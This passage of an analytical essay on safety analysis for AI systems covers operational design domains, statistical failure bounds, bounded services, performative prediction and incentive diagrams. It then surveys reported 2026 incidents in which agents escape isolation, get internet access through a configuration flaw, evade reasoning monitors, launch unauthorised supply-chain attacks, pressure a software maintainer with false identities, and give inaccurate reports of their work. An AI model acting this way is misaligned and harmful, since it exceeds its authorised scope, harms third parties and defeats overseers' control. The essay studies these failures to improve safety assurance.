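The filter works because chess has a complete rulebook, which most activities lack. Engineers who automate road vehicles instead write an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions under which a system should work properly, such as road type and weather. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Because the description can't keep the car out of a snowstorm, the car has to detect that it has left its domain and then hand over to a driver or stop.

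*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes using operational design domains (ODDs) for AI in general. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where people will use it, and that a general model has too many uses for anyone to assess all the risks. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf would similarly require a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model.

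Her version of an ODD has five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including those whose data trained the model
- the "vector", or route by which harm can arise, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age and race
- the assets at stake

Assessors go through the categories and ask what hazards could arise from combinations of them. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. If someone uses the classifier on non-white skin, the likely harm is a missed cancer. She rates this risk 2B, where 2 is the second-highest of four severity levels and B is the second-highest of five frequency levels. After the developer makes changes, the assessors rate the hazard again, repeating this until they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

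Khlaaf also objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. A system can meet its specification and still hurt someone, so the hazard list has to include correct outputs as well as errors. This matters more as systems become more capable. A superhuman biology adviser may make very few mistakes, and its most dangerous output could be an accurate answer to someone who would misuse it.

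Other researchers have since adapted ODDs to particular fields. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts from the kinds of data an aircraft's software can encounter, whereas car makers usually start from driving scenarios. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies them to systems that the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2024) recommends identifying, assessing and reducing AI hazards before they threaten roads or airspace.

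A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) calls for every safety case to describe the domain in which the system will operate. The paper points out that these descriptions depend on people's understanding of how conditions vary. A description can therefore omit a condition nobody thought of, such as a new reflective road paint that dazzles a vehicle's cameras. Good results elsewhere are weak evidence that the system will handle such a condition, because a system can be superhuman at closed-world tasks and brittle in open-world situations, as Fletcher and Khan note.

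Of the three boundaries in the chess example, an ODD is closest to authorised scope, since it records where people may use the system.

### Checking everything, or checking a sample

Fixed boundaries are most useful when the domain is small enough to check completely. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, counting the empty board and finished games. The game is over in 958 of them, which leaves 4,520 where a player has to move. An inspector who spent one second on each of those would finish in about 75 minutes.

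If a program always gives the same reply to the same position, this check can prove that it never makes an illegal or losing move against any opponent. The organiser could then copy the approved replies into a table and switch the program off, to remove any doubt about what else it might do. If the replies depend on chance or on memories of earlier games, the inspector also has to check every reply the program could give. In either case, the proof covers only the replies, not what else could happen in the room, because a real game is still a rich domain.

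Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need over 10^23 years to check them all. Most useful domains are at least as large, so the analyst has to test a sample.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

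p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n tests would happen less than 5% of the time. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The limit applies only if the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Positions from the same chess game resemble each other, so 3,000 positions from 50 games are not 3,000 independent tests. Tests on 3,000 opening positions would be weak evidence about the failure rate in endgames.

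The upper limit on the error rate can also be much higher for one group of patients than for all patients. Suppose the skin-cancer classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients, of whom 60 have dark skin. The limit is 0.1% for all patients but 3/60, or 5%, for those 60. If a mistake in this group is the hazard on the list, the hospital needs to test more patients with dark skin, because testing others won't lower the 5% limit.

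Examiners who miss failures weaken the limit too. If they notice only a fraction d of the failures, the limit after n apparently clean tests becomes 3/(dn). If they catch half, 3,000 such tests support a limit of 0.2%. When the system knows more than its examiners, d may be unknown, and then the calculation gives no usable limit.

Khlaaf warns against measuring software as if it were hardware. Hardware components fail at random and engineers can measure how often, whereas software fails systematically because of flaws in its design. The 3/n limit can still apply to software that always fails on the same inputs, since chance determines which inputs users send. But it doesn't identify the flaw or measure how bad the consequences are. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, which could be acceptable for a film recommender but not for an insulin pump.

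### Superhuman ability inside limits

The procedure doesn't require a weak system. Several proposals would combine superhuman ability with fixed limits, though they fix different ones.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could reach a superintelligent level as a collection of services, without any single agent that can do everything. In his example, a translation system receives a text and returns a translation, which ends the task. The system might know more chemistry and philosophy than any person, because such knowledge improves translations, but nothing in the task rewards it for planning what happens afterwards. Drexler also separates learning from use, so each released version can stay the same while other services develop its replacement.

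Drexler expected optimisation to keep services within their tasks, because training that penalises computing costs as well as errors should remove abilities a task doesn't need. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS is short for "comprehensive AI services") objects that he neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. A translator built from one of these can usually also play chess and answer chemistry questions. Sharing one expensive model among many products is often cheaper than training a new model for each, so cost can favour general models over specialised ones.

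The objection weakens Drexler's claim that components will lack off-task abilities. It is a weaker objection to his other controls, which limit what information reaches a component, how much computing power it may use, and whether it keeps memories between tasks. An analyst can verify these limits without knowing everything the model can do.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced a team, led by Suleyman, to build "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He cited a diagnostic system that solved 85% of the case challenges in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for doctors. Such a system excels in only one domain, so it is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suleyman expects a series of these systems to pose "less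 severe alignment or containment challenges".

*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would accept less than the maximum capability to keep humans in control. But one of Suleyman's three main applications is an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, and it is hard to think of a subject outside that domain. A safety analyst would need a list of what the companion may do, which the phrase "tend towards" doesn't provide.

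A shorter announcement from the same day, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable". This definition assumes what a safety analysis is supposed to establish. If one of Microsoft's systems escaped control, the company could correctly say that the system was not a humanist superintelligence, but that would not help anyone regain control of it.

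Much tighter limits apply to a question-answerer that outputs only checkable proofs. The user submits a mathematical statement in a formal language, and a powerful program searches for a proof. A small separate checker then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and releases the proof only if it does. Users don't have to trust the program that found the proof, because a sound checker rejects any invalid step, however capable the program is. People still have to inspect the checker, but it can be short enough to inspect thoroughly.

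A program can use a proof to send a message. A theorem usually has many proofs, and a program that can choose freely among 1,024 of them can send 10 bits of its own choosing. Long proofs leave room for much longer messages. Operators can prevent this by releasing only the word "proved", which is how the proof-reporting machine in the discussion of rich domains works. They should also release it at a fixed time, since a program that can choose which of 1,024 seconds to reply in can still send 10 bits.

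Getting no proof is less informative, because the statement may be false or unprovable, the search may have failed, or the program may have withheld a proof it found. Most practical questions are also hard to translate exactly into mathematics. A proof that a bridge will stand is about equations that describe the bridge, and those equations may omit a crack in the steel.

| Proposal | Task boundary | System boundary | Authorised scope |
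|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Fixed, since each task has limited time, resources and effects | Fixed for each released version | Left to the people who order the service |
| Humanist superintelligence | Partly fixed, by a preference for single domains | Not specified | Fixed, by restrictions on autonomy |
| Proof-only question-answerer | Fixed, by the formal language and the checker | Fixed, if the checker stays outside the program's reach | Left to the people who choose the statements |

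### How the limits give way

The diagnostic system may output only text, but a doctor can operate on someone based on that text. Sotos compares an intelligence that cannot communicate or move anything to a patient with locked-in syndrome, and considers it harmless while it stays that way. He counts words as a way of changing the world, so anything useful enough to sell is no longer locked in. Even the one-word answer "proved" could do harm if the statement being proved was that a certain program breaks a bank's encryption.

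Analysts have to look for this kind of failure in how people act on the system's outputs, because its logs contain only outputs of the permitted type. A hospital can compare patients whose doctors followed the advice with similar patients whose doctors overruled it, and can check whether doctors have stopped overruling it. It can also test the doctors on simulated cases with planted errors. If they accept most of the errors, their approval is not a safeguard, and analysts have to write the hazard list as if the system were making the decisions.

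Training can make matters worse by rewarding persuasion. Suppose a treatment cures 90% of the patients who take it. Half of all patients offered the treatment accept it after a plain description, and 90% accept it after an exaggerated one. A system rewarded for the proportion of all these patients who are cured scores 0.45 with the plain description and 0.81 with the exaggerated one. Drexler would reward advice by how well it works if people follow it, so both descriptions score 0.9 and the system gains nothing by exaggerating. He acknowledges that competition may still favour systems with appealing messages, since customers choose which system to buy.

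Users can also remove a limit by connecting tools, as with the short program that would turn the sealed question-answerer into an agent. The model stays the same, but a filter on its outputs then checks only one part of a larger system. An operator might notice this from requests that arrive seconds apart all night, each quoting the previous answer and an error message. If users run the model on their own computers, no operator sees the requests, so the analysis has to cover the model with whatever tools its users are likely to add.

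People can combine bounded services into an unbounded one. Suppose one service writes an advertising plan, another buys the advertisements and a third reports the sales. Each finishes its task within minutes. If someone feeds the sales report back to the planner, the combination can pursue sales indefinitely, although nobody built a system with an open-ended goal. Drexler warns that coupled services could come to act like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

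An analyst can look for this in advance by drawing an arrow from each service to every other service that uses its output. If the arrows form a loop and some service in the loop can spend money, send messages or run code, the time limits on the separate tasks no longer limit how long the whole system runs. Once the system is in use, the signs are work that continues after the last human request is complete, spending that grows without a new order, and actions that no one can trace to a request.

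When services are combined, their errors also add up. If each of 20 services fails at most once in 1,000 uses, a job that needs all of them can fail up to 2% of the time. That limit assumes each service receives from the others the kinds of input it was tested on. A planner tested on requests from humans may never have been tested on a sales report written by another machine.

### Competition from agents

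Many people expect general-purpose agents to replace bounded tools, even if the tools are safer. Drexler describes two versions of this belief. One is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably produce such agents. The other is that the agents will be so valuable that developers won't be able to resist building them.

He replies to the first that separate services can design better algorithms, chips and tests, as separate research groups do now, so improvement doesn't have to happen inside one system. He replies to the second that customers want a car driven, a patient treated or a theorem proved, and that services could do all of these. If a new need arises, a development service can build a new service for it.

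The hardest part of the objection is that a tool that waits for human approval may be too slow to compete with an agent that doesn't. Drexler concedes this for tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, but denies it for strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and there is more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can also approve fast responses in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy.

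This reply is convincing for a few large decisions but less so for long jobs made up of many small ones. If a software project takes 200 steps and a person needs five minutes to approve each, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. A competitor whose agent does everything in an hour, with one human check at the end, will usually get the contract. Drexler's scheme allows agents with stable, limited tasks, so the slower company could use one too, but its analyst would then have to consider everything the agent can do between checks.

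Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, and he does not claim that bounded services will keep risky agents from appearing. He calls agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, a particularly difficult problem. Suleyman also accepts that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and says that companies and governments will have to coordinate to address this.

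A bounded diagnostic tool doesn't become more dangerous when a rival sells an unrestricted agent, but it doesn't protect anyone from that agent. Drexler hopes that superintelligent security services could provide that protection, but people would have to build and deploy them before unrestricted agents arrive.

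## Safety analysis when the system can change its environment

Suppose the organiser of the chess tournament reconnects the AI system to the network so that it can publish commentary between moves, and lets it run commands on the hall's computers. It plays no better, but it can now do much more than return one legal move. A system that can act on its surroundings can make false four assumptions that the five-step analysis relied on: that the list of hazards was complete, that the tests resembled real use, that the safeguards stayed as the organiser installed them, and that the system did not influence the officials' judgement.

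### Hazards that nobody listed

An analyst could go through everything a move by the sealed chess computer can do. The connected system works in an open-ended environment, so nobody has a list of its possible actions. If it is also cognitively uncontainable, meaning people cannot hold all its strategies in their heads, any list of hazards they write will probably be incomplete.

A system can surprise its operators through persistence alone, even if it is no cleverer than they are. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It turned the failures into new evaluations and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. According to OpenAI, a model that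 keeps working on a problem has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

This way of extending the list works only for hazards whose first occurrence people can tolerate. For other hazards, it helps to list outcomes instead of methods. "The system guesses the network password" covers one route out of the hall, whereas "the system gains control of a computer outside the hall" also covers routes the analyst has not imagined. The organiser then has to watch for the outcome, for example by checking outside computers for commands that came from the hall.

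### Tests that no longer match real use

The 3/n bound gave an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests, provided that the tests resembled the inputs in use. Suppose the system's own actions now move 5% of its use into situations that no test covered. The analyst has no evidence about those situations and has to allow for failure every time, so the limit becomes

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 0.095% + 5% ≈ 5.1%.

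If u is the share of use in untested situations, the general formula is

limit = (1 − u) × 3/n + u.

| Share of use in untested situations | Limit after 3,000 clean tests | Limit after 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Running a thousand times as many tests of the old kind barely changes the last three rows. The 5.1% is a worst case, not a forecast. If the system failed in only one in ten untested situations, the limit would be about 0.6%, but the analyst would have to test those situations to support the one-in-ten figure.

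The analyst can also try to find an upper limit for u. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen uses and find all of them within the tested conditions, u is at most about 0.1%, and the overall limit falls to about 0.2%. The overall limit combines two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so it holds with at least 90%. The reviewers must be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation, and their result applies only to the period they sampled. They need to repeat the check when a system's effects accumulate, because u could be 0.1% in January and 5% in June.

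OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, acknowledging that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that doesn't plan can change the data it depends on. For example, if a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, the bank may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative" and describes them mathematically.

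Write θ for the parameters of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on its predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the cases that it helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the optimal model and the stable model can differ.

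Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when nobody makes a prediction, and each percentage point by which a model's prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the true chance of heads. A model trained on the undisturbed coin predicts 60%, which raises the true chance to 63%. Retraining gives a prediction of 63%, which raises the chance to 63.9%. Repeated retraining settles at about 64.3%, where the prediction matches the true chance. If μ is the coin's natural lean above 50% (here 0.1) and ε is the strength of the model's influence (here 0.3), the stable model leans by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε).

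| Model | Prediction of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the undisturbed coin | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its prediction is wrong by 7.5 points. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

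A safety analyst could misread either model. The stable model looks trustworthy because its predictions come true and retraining no longer changes it, but the bank's model may be correctly predicting defaults that its own interest rates cause. The optimal model scores better partly because it has a greater effect on the world.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge, or may converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes variants that retrain in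 smaller steps or protect under-represented groups.

The theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption often fails when a system's effects last. A borrower whom the old model drove into debt is still in debt when the bank installs a new one, so the new model starts with customers whose finances have already changed.

### Learners that exploit their own influence

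A model can also learn to change the data it receives because doing so improves its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. When a crash predictor trained in summer encounters snow in winter, the shift is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow. Some auto-induced shifts are desirable, such as a collision alarm making collisions rarer. The paper's concern is a recommender that gets better results by making its users more predictable.

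"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that is present and one that training reveals to the learner. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender could improve its accuracy by driving the difficult ones away. But if its training considers only the current click, this incentive normally stays hidden, and the recommender behaves as if it didn't exist.

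To find out what reveals a hidden incentive, they had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected every time. Cooperation counted as a failure here because it meant the agent was giving up current reward to improve its future conditions.

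Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often failed by cooperating, although the reward was unchanged. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three runs out of five without population-based training. Its current and previous moves tended to match, so cooperation appeared to bring an immediate reward.

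Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users visited less often if the site showed them unwelcome articles. A small neural network chose the articles, and the researchers scored it on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift further and the audience change faster. The audience typically had only one type of user after a few hundred steps.

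The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. An analyst who tested a weak prototype would therefore have concluded that population-based training was safer.

The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it made. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Because they had built the shift into the simulation, the experiment can't show how much real readers change, but it does show that changing the training method can make a learner exploit its influence while its official goal stays the same. For such a learner, the untested share u would probably grow with ability, because moving people into new situations would improve its score.

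### Influence as a side effect and as a means

A recommender might change people's opinions by accident, or because the changed opinions produce more clicks. The resulting opinions may be the same, but the analyst should expect the system to behave differently afterwards in each case. When influencing people improves its score, a more capable system will tend to find better ways to do it and may work around obstacles. An obstacle is more likely to stop accidental influence, because the system has no such tendency in that case.

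Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to tell where the second kind of influence is possible. The analyst draws a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and one point represents the system's decision and another its payoff. For the recommender, the diagram contains two routes:

- posts shown → user's opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

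The first route runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the clicks, which are the payoff, so the system may have an incentive to control those opinions. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible for a variable if and only if a path runs from the decision through that variable to the payoff. Roughly, the incentive exists if changing how the decision affects the variable, while keeping everything else the same, would change the system's expected payoff.

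If the diagram is correct, a missing path rules out the incentive, whatever the numbers are. When there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers, since a user's opinions might have hardly any effect on her clicks.

The researchers suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks rather than actual ones, using a separate model trained on a user's original preferences. The system would then get no reward for changing her opinions, but it would still benefit from showing posts she likes. The arrow from posts to opinions remains, so her opinions may drift as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy would cause. An analyst therefore has to check for them separately, for example by comparing users who see the recommendations with similar users who don't.

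The same diagram describes human oversight if one replaces posts with the system's reports, opinions with the supervisor's beliefs, and clicks with her approval. Any training that rewards approval contains this path from reports through beliefs to approval. Ignoring her approval would remove the path but also the oversight, so the usual remedy is to make sure her beliefs depend on more than the system's reports.

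Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strengths of two incentives, requires the analyst to know the causal relationships, and works poorly when those relationships change. The last limitation is serious here because a system that gets a new tool may add an arrow to the diagram, and the proof applies only to the original diagram.

### Safeguards and people within the system's reach

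A chess program's filter for illegal moves is hard to defeat because a chess move can't alter it. A system that can run commands may be able to switch the filter off or find a way around it. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action one time in a million. But if all three run on one computer that the system can shut down, their failures aren't independent and the one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply.

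Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents were supposed to stay inside a controlled environment, but they exchanged messages through an internal system meant for another purpose and looked for ways around their isolation. They were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks, and nobody had ordered an attack. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response.

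OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration flaw in OpenAI's new system to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The safeguard had not changed since people installed it, but they had not noticed the flaw.

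Some safeguards monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the models to evade, so it does not yet show that they tend to do so. Still, a safety argument that relies on these monitors can no longer be based on evasion being too difficult for the model.

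In July, AISI ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in total. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of the runs, and that one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The article rightly warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for products, because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards.

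AISI later tested whether the agents had mistaken real people for parts of the simulation, using Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind the most severe case. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers rewrote the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall, and the model sometimes agreed that an attack would cause harm and then went ahead. An operator therefore can't count on correcting such a model just by telling it the facts, though Anthropic said that its own internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

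### How often systems leave their authorised scope

In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were not part of the task, and the targets were outside the models' authorised scope. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were turned off.

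In OpenAI's own evaluations, however, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be correct, since they cover different situations. AISI's rates also reflect both willingness and skill, because they count only completed attacks. Astra may have attempted more attacks than Sol, succeeded more often, or both. Which of these happened matters to a developer who has to decide between better training and tighter access, but not to the owner of the targeted software.

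A few days after one of AISI's reports, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also mentioned how it reported its work to users, which is a second concern because an operator who gets an inaccurate report can't easily tell that the system exceeded its scope.

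Tom's Guide reports that by late September, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, which they traced to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for such cases. They define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. An investigator can apply this definition without determining the agent's motives or how intelligent it is.

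### Whether the distinction matters before superintelligence

Whether a system can change its environment matters long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The simulated news recommender was a tiny network, and even a credit model as simple as a spreadsheet can make its own tests out of date if a bank acts on its output.

A system's ability matters more for whether people can repair the damage. In 2026, people could usually find out what had happened. The maintainer recognised a bad contribution, investigators reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI wrote new tests based on what its staff saw. They could do this because the agents left readable evidence that people could understand. A system far better than its investigators at computer security and persuasion might leave no such evidence and give no one reason to look for it.

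Analysts can study present systems to find out which assumptions fail, but they should be cautious about inferring that failures will stay recoverable. It would be better to drop the fixed-boundary assumptions when a system's access changes, such as the first time it can run code, spend money or contact strangers. Waiting until it meets a definition of superintelligence would be too late.

### Three safety arguments and when they expire

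*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about a system "in a given context". If the system can change the context, the argument needs to state when it stops applying. An analyst can still argue that the system is unable to cause a particular harm, has no incentive to, or lacks the access needed to do so.

| Argument | Evidence for it | When it expires |
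|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system fails at the necessary steps even when testers help it try | A new model, harness or tool arrives, or many more copies run |
| Incentives | No path runs from the decision through the harmful variable to the payoff, and behaviour in tests agrees | Someone changes the reward, the training method or the system's tools |
| Limits on access | Attempts to escape fail, and people have inspected the barriers | Someone adds a connection, or a system more capable than those used in the escape tests arrives |

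**Inability.** This argument can expire sooner than it seems. Suppose that escaping from a test environment would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that a system's 50% time horizon is 10 hours. With β = 1, METR's success curve gives

1 / (1 + 40/10) = 20%,

which is hardly inability. To bring the chance down to 1%, the horizon would have to be about 24 minutes. Even then, if 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed with a probability of 99.9%. Copies of one model don't fail independently, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an argument about one agent clearly doesn't cover a crowd. If the horizons of new models doubled every four months, each agent's chance would also roughly double from 1% in the first four months.

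A developer can design training so that the argument from incentives is at least partly true. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends not rewarding exploits, penalising models that try to hack their test environments, tracking whether models recognise tests, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. In a causal diagram, hiding the reasoning removes the path from it through the grader to the reward, so the model doesn't gain by writing innocent-looking reasoning.

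The argument fails if the trained model pursues something other than its reward, because the diagram includes only the specified reward. The results of Krueger and colleagues also suggest that an incentive hidden under one training method may appear under another. A diagram that shows no problematic incentive therefore needs support from observed behaviour. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and depends more on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

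OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their environment or contact agents they should not be able to reach. If they fail, that is good evidence that a similar number of models of similar ability would also fail in a similar amount of time. It is weaker evidence about a successor, so the tests have to be repeated whenever a stronger model appears.

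A model's access also changes after training, when employees may connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A developer who reused a safety argument from training for deployment would be relying on barriers that no longer exist, but OpenAI requires a new safety review at each stage. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

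Using all three arguments is safer than using one, as long as they don't rest on the same fact. "It can't escape because the network is closed" and "it can't reach a bank because the network is closed" both fail if somebody opens the network. An analyst can check for a shared premise by assuming that one premise is false and counting the arguments that still hold.

### Physical limits, institutions and slow deployment

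Sceptics reply that no system can change its environment without limit. Making chips, expanding the electricity supply and running laboratory experiments all take time. Banks, courts and regulators can delay or block a plan, and companies adopt new systems slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can withhold the access, money and authority that make a system powerful. Similarly, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as credentials or tools.

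Some events of 2026 support this reply, because institutions did limit these systems. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and OpenAI stopped its training for 11 days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release.

Slow deployment can only delay hazards that need deployment, so it offered less protection against the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Physical limits also matter more for some hazards than for others. Someone growing a microbe has to wait for the culture, however good the design is, but copying stolen data may take minutes.

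Institutions can act only on what they know. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching public healthcare spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and three other government systems. The portal held only aggregate figures, but the government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. An argument from institutions therefore requires

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the system < time until serious harm.

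According to IT之家, OpenAI has shortened the third term and can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement, but stopping in 35 seconds rather than an hour makes little difference if nobody notices the problem for a month.

Every system has limits, as the sceptics say, and a safety analysis should use them. It has to name the limit that stops each hazard and estimate how quickly that limit takes effect. For one route to a weapon, an analysis could use the claim that suppliers check customers before selling dangerous materials, which an inspector can test by placing false orders. The claim that society would react in time is much harder to test. It also assumes that the system won't influence the people who have to react, although one agent in AISI's tests has already tried to influence a software maintainer.
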